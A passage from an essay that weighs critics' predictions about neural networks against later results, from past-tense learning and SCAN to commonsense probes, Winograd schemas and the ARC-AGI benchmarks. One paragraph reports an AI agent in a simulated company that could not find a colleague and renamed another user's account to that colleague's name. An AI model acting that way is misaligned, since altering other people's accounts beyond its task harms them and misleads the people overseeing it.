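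Kirov and Cotterell also tested whether the network resembled people on made-up verbs such as "rife", for which volunteers had offered "rifed" or "rofe". The correlation between the network's probabilities and the volunteers' choices was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, against 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner. But in 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights and found that the correlation varied a good deal from run to run. When they averaged over many runs, the older rule learner matched people better than the network did.

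A network can learn the English past tense from about 3,200 verbs, a plausible number for a person to learn from, but it is still unclear whether it learns as people do. Children are often reported to get irregular verbs right, then wrong, then right again. Kirov and Cotterell did not see this overall pattern in their network, though individual verbs did waver in this way.

### Marcus and the last digit

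Pinker and Prince had raised the lack of variables as one complaint among many. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, made it into a precise argument about what networks can learn. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book on the subject, illustrates it with this exercise:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
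| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People answer 1111 because they take the rule to be "copy the input". A network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit generally answered 1110.

The reason lies in how backpropagation changes a weight. Roughly,

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

In all four training examples the last input digit is 0, so the last term is 0 for every weight leading out of the last input unit. Those weights never change from their random starting values. The weights leading into the last output unit change only in response to that unit's own error, and its correct value is always 0, so it learns to output 0 every time. The other three output units learn to copy, but this does not help the fourth. Hidden units shared by all the outputs do not help enough, because each output still has to learn separately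 how to use them.

Marcus calls the region covered by the examples the training space. Networks often handle new combinations of familiar digit values well, and these lie inside the space, but a 1 in a position that has only ever held a 0 lies outside it. Marcus trained one network to invert a number when a switch was off and copy it when the switch was on. The inversion examples covered all 16 possible inputs, but the copying examples included only numbers ending in 0. The network failed to copy 1111, even though the inversion examples had given it experience with a 1 as the last digit.

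Elman's sentence network failed in the same way with words. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Marcus and his colleagues had evidence that people can extend patterns to new items very early in life. Seven-month-old infants heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", then looked longer toward new syllables that broke the pattern than toward new syllables that kept it. Critics replied that infants may have powerful ways of generalizing without rules, and that they may have learned to generalize in these ways.

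Marcus limited his conclusion to what networks learn from these examples. He accepted that some weights copy all four digits, but argued that training does not find them, whereas Minsky and Papert had said that perceptrons cannot represent parity. A network that represents the whole number with a single unit avoids the problem, because a connection of strength 1 copies any number. Marcus also conceded that 1110 is a mathematically sound inference from the data. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described the popular networks of the day as "just a small corner in a vast space of possible network models". *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) supports this caution, finding that a learning algorithm's ability to judge whether two unfamiliar letters are identical may depend on how the letters are encoded and on the training procedure.

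Large language models are in a different part of that space. They break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so they seldom use an input unit that training has not changed. Their attention mechanism can also carry information from any earlier position in a text to the current one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. These components work for "blicket" as well as for "rose". Marcus had written that an architecture implementing symbol manipulation might avoid the limitation, so he could count attention as support for his view, much as critics can when a model succeeds by running a program.

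Another of his examples has held up better. From "Dweezil is the sibling of Moon", people infer that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil, but a network that stores each person separately might not make that inference. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The gap concerned facts learned in training, and models can usually reverse a fact that is stated in the prompt.

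Marcus has since presented his 2001 book as an early warning about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. By his account, the book used the example of an aunt who wins a lottery. A network that represents people by overlapping features will tend to infer that people similar to her won it too. Language models do sometimes credit one person with another's achievements, so the tendency he warned about is real. But he did not predict how often such errors would occur or when, and hallucinations also have other causes, such as training that rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

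### SCAN: "jump" and "jump twice"

By 2017 networks were translating between languages well enough that the old objections could seem out of date. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed a test that separates systematic understanding from broad familiarity. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, such as "jump around left twice". The network has to turn each into the correct sequence of actions, for example a left turn and then a jump for "jump left". Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and varied what they left out of training. The best results were as follows:

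| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", taught only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", taught only by itself | 1.2% |

The first result is impressive, and one network still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But a network trained on "run", "run twice" and "jump" failed on "jump twice", almost exactly the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had said networks allow. "Turn left" went better because the same turning action also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", while the jumping action occurred only with the bare command. A person who had grasped the rule would have needed no examples of "jump" in combination, but the network improved gradually as they were added, getting 38.3% right with 8 examples and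 88.4% with 32.

Some researchers doubted that SCAN was the right test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that it does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Treating "jump" as a special case is somewhat reasonable for a network that has only seen the word alone, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their test might be too opaque for a program. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes later work with Baroni that tested new arrangements of words the network had already seen in combination. The networks did considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement from a network that processes word order and word meaning separately. This can be read as supporting the critics, since the designers had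 built in part of the structure.

### Training for systematicity

Lake and Baroni had suggested several remedies, including "learning to learn", in which a network practices on many small problems governed by similar rules. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they tried this themselves by training a standard transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on a long series of miniature languages. Each had its own made-up words, a few worked examples and some new phrases to interpret. Memorizing one language was no help with the next, so the network had to get better at working out meanings from examples.

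On new miniature languages, the network was about as accurate as adult volunteers, who gave the systematic answer roughly 80% of the time, and it made some of the same mistakes. It also solved the "jump" problem in SCAN almost perfectly, but it failed when the test required longer outputs than those it was trained on.

Lake and Baroni's result is the best evidence against the claim that networks need built-in symbols to be systematic, because their network had no symbolic component. It also partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism, since practice on thousands of tiny artificial languages pushes a network toward systematicity. But Lake and Baroni had to design that practice for the purpose, and children do not get it.

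With help, large language models can overcome the problem of length too. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into shorter ones and solve those first. The model then got at least 99% right, even on the longer commands. With ordinary step-by-step examples it got only 16% right, so it had probably not just memorized SCAN from the internet. However, the researchers supplied the plan for breaking up the commands.

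Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug reported in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025) that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations when the network and its training data are large enough. The training examples have to cover enough of the possible combinations, which fits the gradual improvement on "jump". When the networks succeeded, the researchers could read the separate parts of a task from the activity of the hidden units with a simple linear calculation. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second step requires parts of some kind, but their dilemma leaves unsettled whether these parts qualify as symbols.

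### Verdicts on the strong and weak claims

None of these critics gave a date. Each argument has a strong form, that networks cannot do something, and a weak form, that they do not do it reliably or need far more data than people do.

| Argument | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn | Networks cannot explain systematic thought except by implementing symbols: not scorable | Ordinary training does not guarantee systematicity: hit |
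| Pinker and Prince | Networks without explicit rules cannot master the past tense: miss | Networks do not learn it the way people do: open |
| Marcus | Networks cannot extend a rule outside their training space: mixed | They do so unreliably, or only with far more data: mixed |

Pinker and Prince's forecast counts as a miss, with the reservation that they denied making the strong claim. Many readers still took that claim from their paper, and Kirov and Cotterell report that the critique persuaded many linguists to dismiss neural networks altogether.

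Marcus's strong claim is rated mixed because it can fairly be read as being about the networks he analyzed in 1998 or about neural networks in general. He showed why it is correct for the networks he analyzed, but it is wrong in general, since language models can copy a new word or continue a new pattern from a few examples. *Perceptrons* was also right about the networks it analyzed but wrong about neural networks in general.

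On the weak claim, networks have become much more reliable since "jump", but they still learn from far more data than children do. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Some of that text teaches facts that no child knows, so the comparison overstates how much a network needs to learn grammar alone. The critics of 1988 and 1998 were still right to ask how much a learner can get from a few examples, and enthusiasts who pointed only to final performance did not answer that question.

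## Test questions chosen to make models fail

Since 2020, critics of large language models have often argued from examples. A critic asks the newest model an easy question, publishes its ridiculous answer and concludes that such models do not understand the world. Many of these articles contain no explicit forecast, but readers could reasonably take them to mean that larger models of the same design would keep failing. Giving the old questions to newer models tests that expectation.

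### Trophies, cookies and cranberry juice

In January 2020 Gary Marcus tested GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion weights. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, his article in The Gradient, reports that the model completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but chose Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It also answered that two trophies plus one made five, and that four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies. Marcus did not say what a larger model would do. He took the failures as evidence against the idea that a model can learn to reason from data alone, and as a sign that researchers should consider other approaches.

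OpenAI kept the approach and made the model about a hundred times larger. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported similar failures in GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one prompt, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When another prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. Marcus and Davis concluded that more data gives a more fluent imitation of language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence", which is closer to a forecast.

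Marcus and Davis had chosen these examples from a larger set, which they published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). The set contained 157 tests of about 80 prompts, which were designed to be hard and partly screened in advance for failure. GPT-3 still succeeded on 71 tests, or 45%.

### The 2022 retest

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of the GPT-2 prompts and six of the GPT-3 prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He reported the results in *My Bet* (2022), which defended a wager on image generation. By his count the model got between five and seven of the nine right and 4.5 of the six. Alexander thought this followed a pattern in which a critic says that some task requires true intelligence, a bigger "pattern-matcher" does it a year or two later, and the critics move on to a slightly harder task.

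Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran all 80 prompts on the newer version. It succeeded on 40 (50%), hardly better than in 2020. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. If a model's answers vary between attempts and are right half the time, retesting only the questions it failed will make its score seem to rise from 0% to 50%, even though the model hasn't changed. Davis and Marcus also found a question that the newer version got wrong after the older one had got it right. Six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The old model counted seven, which is correct, and the new one counted five.

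Grading also affected the results. On the six prompts Alexander used, Davis and Marcus recorded three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. One prompt concerned a lawyer whose only clean suit is a bathing suit. Alexander gave half credit for an answer that suggested wearing it to court and apologizing, while Davis and Marcus failed a very similar answer.

The 2022 retest was therefore weak evidence of progress, but the next one was much stronger. In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had answered all 15 questions correctly. In a 2022 reply titled *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples avoid such blunders*, Steven Pinker had doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the mistakes Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. His doubt proved wrong for the published examples. Davis and Marcus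 agreed in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes.

### One child and a dispute about scale

Alexander also asked a five-year-old the same questions, and the child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that a middling score does not show that a model lacks some component of the adult mind, because nobody would say that a five-year-old lacks one.

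This is a very weak experiment. It involved one child, and the person asking the questions had a view to defend. The percentages match 11 and 9.5 correct answers out of 15, a gap of one and a half questions. The choice of questions also put the model at a disadvantage, because the list consisted of questions that earlier GPTs had failed and included none chosen because five-year-olds fail them. Still, the comparison shows that calling a question "easy for any human" is a claim that should be tested.

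Alexander argued more broadly that if each model reasons better than the last, and all of them are far smaller than a human brain, their failures are weak evidence of what a brain-sized model could do. GPT-2 had about one billion weights and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He suggested that a comparable figure for the brain might be 100 trillion, which he called an irresponsible guess.

Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* that he had offered these failures as evidence, never as proof. He wrote that researchers had given scaling a very expensive trial, and that a new study with 442 authors had found that only some abilities improved with model size. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%, against Alexander's 34%.

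Both pairs of numbers are still open and may be hard to settle. Developers have since trained models on human ratings, used reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) to improve their reasoning, and enabled them to run programs. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) treats the reasoning models as language models with extra training. Marcus could call some of the same changes a step toward the hybrids he recommended. He named a test at the time, after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what even a "GPT-10" would do badly. Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if the model could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. But he required the model to be just like GPT-3, only bigger, and developers have stopped building models like that.

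### Critics who gave a reason

Some critics also explained why they expected a failure to last. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, with no access to what words refer to, cannot learn meaning. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes the scenes meant to expose the octopus. In one, the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion. In another, she has a couple of sticks, an angry bear is chasing her, and she asks for advice.

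Chatbots now give usable advice about bears and catapults. Bender and Koller can answer that many of these systems also learned from images and human ratings, so they are not the octopus, and that useful advice does not prove understanding. Their general claim can't be scored, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, teaches it to students as a live controversy. But an appendix to their paper makes a testable claim, which proved wrong for small sums. GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. GPT-3 was such a model. In May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference, GPT-3's developers reported that it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after seeing a few examples, though it usually failed with five-digit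 numbers.

Yann LeCun made a similar argument on a podcast in January 2022. He said that if an object sits on a table and someone pushes the table, the object moves too, but that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By March 2023, GPT-4 could answer a question about what happens to the object. A model can apparently infer the answer from the many books that describe trays, carts and moving furniture, even if no book states it directly. GPT-4 was also trained on images, which partly defends LeCun's claim, although earlier models trained on text could often answer such questions. His wider view, that text is a poor source of physical knowledge, does not depend on this example.

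Also in March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT cannot explain the rules of syntax. They said the programs might therefore take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. They reported no test of this, and readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT reportedly got the correct interpretation at once. The essay also claimed that these programs can learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of English, some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently, which counts against the claim, at least for the languages tested.

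### Hofstadter's reversal

Unlike most of these critics, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter publicly changed his mind. In 2018 he tested Google Translate, by then a deep network, on a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the program produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the distinction between the two owners. A translator who understood the passage would have found another way to mark it. Hofstadter thought a machine could in principle do this one day, but that the day was very far off.

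In June 2022 Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as what fried eggs eat for breakfast, to which it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter concluded that the model was unaware of its own ignorance. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022) replied within days that the same model could reject his questions, and still answer real ones, if told beforehand that some might be nonsense. A comment there compares GPT-3 to a student who bluffs through an exam because he assumes the teacher wants an answer. Once the conversation contains one bluff, the model is more likely to continue in the same style.

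In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He had abandoned his earlier estimate of how long that would take, but that same summer he still criticized GPT-4's attempt to imitate his prose.

The table sets out the delays. For the 2018 translation, the first success is an estimate.

| Question | Published | Claim about later models | First model known to succeed | Delay | Verdict |
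|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 list | Jan. 2020 | None stated | A later GPT-3 on most, GPT-4 on all nine retested | Up to 38 months | Not scorable |
| GPT-3 list | Aug. 2020 | More data will not bring "trustworthy intelligence" | A later GPT-3 on about four of six, GPT-4 on all six | 22 to 31 months | Mixed |
| "Three plus five equals" | July 2020 | Beyond any model trained only on text | GPT-3 | None | Miss |
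| "His car and her car" | Jan. 2018 | Real understanding is very far off | Probably GPT-4 | About 5 years | Not scorable |
| Breakfast of fried eggs | June 2022 | None stated | The same GPT-3, with new instructions | Days | Not scorable |
| Object on a pushed table | Jan. 2022 | Never, from text | GPT-4 at the latest | At most 14 months | Miss |
| "Too stubborn to talk to" | Mar. 2023 | Such programs may misread it | ChatGPT | Days | Miss |

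Critics who gave a theoretical reason for a failure did worse as forecasters than those who only showed the failure, because they had made more claims that could prove wrong. The GPT-3 list has a mixed record because later models stopped failing its examples, but its complaint about reliability held up for years.

### Repairing an example and repairing the fault

Marcus gave a general reply to such retests in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022). He accepted that GPT-3 had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but argued that what mattered was whether failures of the same general kind could still be found. He and Davis found them easily. That month, people were excited that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's reasoning. Davis found a failure on his first try. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned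 step by step that it would take nine months.

This reply implies a testable prediction. If developers or larger datasets fix only individual examples, scores should rise on the published questions but stay flat on new ones.

At first, results on the new questions supported Marcus. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, most of them written from scratch and the rest altered to be less recognizable. One concerned a woman whose heart rate was normal at 9 a.m. and who died at 11 p.m. GPT-4's answer left open whether she was alive at noon. Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 could not reason, but the 21 problems show only that it reasoned unreliably.

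Later evidence points to real improvement. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions about objects, time and social situations, and its makers keep most of them private. People averaged about 84% on it. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 42% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76% in November 2025. Models could not have memorized unpublished questions, so their ability must have improved. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each solved five of the six new problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

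Changing the wording still exposed a weakness in 2025. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 hard competition problems and made two versions of each, one that could be solved in the same way as the original and one that looked similar but required a different method. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell about 16 percentage points on the second kind, in part because models applied the familiar method without checking that it still worked. Some of the drop must come from the altered problems being harder. Even so, models that got most of the original problems right made the sort of error that Marcus's account predicts.

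Rewording a question can also turn a failure into a success, and the two sides drew opposite lessons from this. GPT-3 answered that the cranberry and grape mixture was safe when Marcus and Davis presented it as a multiple-choice question. They took this as evidence of unreliability, since a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Alexander found that GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but answered "English" when asked for a Trenton native's likely first language. He thought the first answer was sensible, because Americans hardly ever boast to other Americans of speaking fluent English. Both points are fair. Many of the early prompts were unfinished stories, which gave a program trained to continue text no sign that they were test questions. Developers later trained models to treat such prompts as questions, which probably removed many failures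 without greatly improving reasoning.

### Had the models seen the answers?

A later success on a published question might only show that the model had read the critic's article during training.

In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers to his questions by hand, some of them overnight. In January GPT-3 had generated an answer saying that walking downstairs backwards with closed eyes was safe, but now it generated a warning against it. Smith had also read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), he withdrew the charge after OpenAI denied it. The contractors had helped to create a training dataset, and GPT-3 generated its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question could be silly one day and good the next.

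Ordinary leakage is harder to rule out. One commenter on the GPT-4 retest argued that leakage should help little because the critics' articles mostly reproduce wrong answers, but Marcus and Davis had also printed solutions. For the dining table, they recommended tipping it on its side or taking off the legs. In 2022 the newer GPT-3 gave one of these answers to Alexander and the other to Davis and Marcus. That may be a coincidence, since there are few ways to get a table through a door.

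Three checks suggest that leakage cannot explain most of the progress. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each original and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the originals. Another commenter reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4 and got equally good results. Both checks were small. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI ran a larger one, writing new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests partial memorization, but the leading models did about equally well on both.

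Third, models still failed one question years after it was published. The question, from the 2020 set, is what an astronaut on the far side of the Moon sees when she looks toward the Earth during an eclipse. She cannot see the Earth, because the Moon is in the way. GPT-3 failed the question in 2022, and Davis and Marcus report that an OpenAI model still put the Earth in view in late 2024, when it had been online for four years. This contradicts Alexander's remark that every failure Marcus found was corrected within a year or two.

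### The forecast that more failures would turn up

In June 2022, before GPT-4 existed, Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access. The offer applied only if GPT-4 was basically GPT-3 with more data. The formal conditions were never met, but the prediction was right in substance, since Arkoudas and others easily found such failures in 2023.

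The correct prediction was unsurprising, however, since Alexander turned the bet down because he expected the same thing. "Some question will still defeat it" claims only that such a question exists, so no number of correct answers could have refuted it. The original examples had suggested a much riskier claim, that particular questions marked the limits of a whole approach, and most of those limits lasted less than three years.

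The safer claim was still useful. When GPT-4 appeared, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data, which left outsiders unable to anticipate where it would fail. Models did keep failing in unexpected ways. In a simulated company that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built in 2024, an AI agent had to question a colleague over the office chat system. It could not find that person, so it changed another user's name to the colleague's. No one could have predicted this failure from test questions about grape juice and trophies.

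A forecast that models will keep failing is more informative if it includes how often and how seriously they will fail. Alexander made such a forecast in 2023, and an index page to his blog, *Gary Marcus*, preserves it. He gave a 30% chance that in 2028 Marcus could still find three fairly normal situations in which the most advanced language models make ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make, more than half the time. The forecast is still open.

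## Benchmarks built to show a missing ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A critic who builds one to expose a missing ability makes a stronger forecast than one who publishes a single question. One silly answer may come from bad luck or odd wording, but these matter less over several hundred items. Testing people too shows whether the items are easy for humans, and other researchers can repeat the test on later models. SCAN, the dataset with "jump twice", had most of these advantages.

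A low score at launch is weak evidence of a missing ability, because designers pick tasks that current models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC-AGI tests as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". How long the scores stay low and what kind of system finally raises them are more informative.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils and protests. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. He thought it would measure understanding better than the Turing test, in which a machine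 tries to pass for a person in conversation.

Levesque designed his rules to exclude shortcuts. A pair about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" breaks the rules, since pills cannot be pregnant. A pair about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "fast" or "slow" also breaks them, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that always picks the nearest noun should get about half right.

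*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people score about 95% on the Winograd sentences. The best of six programs scored 58% in the only competition, which was held in 2016 and used a set of related pronoun questions. On the Winograd sentences themselves, Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% with a language model in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both models had extra training on pronoun questions. GPT-3 scored about 88% in 2020 without that training.

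Kocijan and colleagues, including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, concluded that the test had not measured common sense. Other researchers had found that word associations alone could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A model can choose the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and removed leftover clues in 2021, the models' scores fell significantly.

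Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a February 2011 email to Davis. He expected engineers to find "clever tricks" that would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right, but he was wrong about the kind of system that would succeed, which turned out to be general-purpose language models. Most of the 2016 entrants had tailored their programs to the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

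The claim that a machine would need common sense to pass was wrong if, as the designers say, the successful models lacked it. If the models did have some common sense, the claim still stands, but neural networks must then have learned it from text.

### ARC and a theory of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

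intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed three examples is more intelligent than the one that needed a million.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few "before" and "after" pairs, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background, and every area they enclose turns yellow. Solving it requires a concept of "inside" but no language or schooling. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing other puzzles should not help much.

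Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test, and this remained true for several years. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while they reached high scores on many other tests.

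In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month, Chollet said that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, and he called language models "an off-ramp" on the way to AGI. By AGI he means a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

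Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5%. Chollet revised his view the same day, calling the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and writing that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

Chollet's forecast about language models has had mixed results. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he and his colleagues maintain that language models without this kind of reasoning still do poorly on the 2019 puzzles, so he was right that larger models of the GPT-4o type would not be enough. But the system that succeeded was a language model with further training, and it came from the company that he thought had slowed the field.

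### From puzzles to games

The later scores rose much faster:

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec. 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | About $4,500 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec. 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | About $12 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Feb. 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | About $0.50 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2025 | GPT-5.2 with added software (public puzzles) | 75% | Under $8 a puzzle |
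| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec. 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar. 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,000 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | $19,000 in total |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a fall in cost from $4,500 to $12. That fall is partly misleading, because much of the saving came from making fewer attempts. The o3 preview had attempted each puzzle 1,024 times.

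"Human level" is also an unclear standard. Two people who took ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, but online volunteers averaged about 64% on its harder public puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, the designers tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. As a group, people can therefore solve every puzzle, but an average test-taker gets about 60%.

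In December 2024, Chollet forecast that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a great deal of computing power. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. His forecast was correct but not surprising, because he was designing the test and already had early results. By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had passed the human average on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

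The foundation suspects that companies trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and in one check Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta without being told the color code. Such training would make the scores weaker evidence of fast learning, because under the test's definition of intelligence, a skill counts for less the more experience it took to acquire.

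ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, makes such preparation harder. It consists of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and the games used for scoring differ deliberately from the public ones. The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than the person, and later levels count for more.

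At first the foundation did not allow a harness, software around a model that manages its memory or tools. It had found that a harness written for known games could raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup held its model back. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations roughly tripled its score.

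The foundation now publishes results both with and without such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the two scores from September, and in it the foundation acknowledges a failed prediction. Before the launch, it had expected models to need many more moves than people, even on games they solved. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

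People are still far cheaper than the 99.9% run, which cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers earned about $18 for each game they finished. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December with the memory features and 70.3% without them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

Supporters of symbolic AI can find some comfort in how the models won. GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own algebraic shorthand. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a neurosymbolic system, in which models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what had happened and planned with it. Symbolic programs without neural networks have done much less well. The one Case and Danger built in *Understanding is Compression,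 Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

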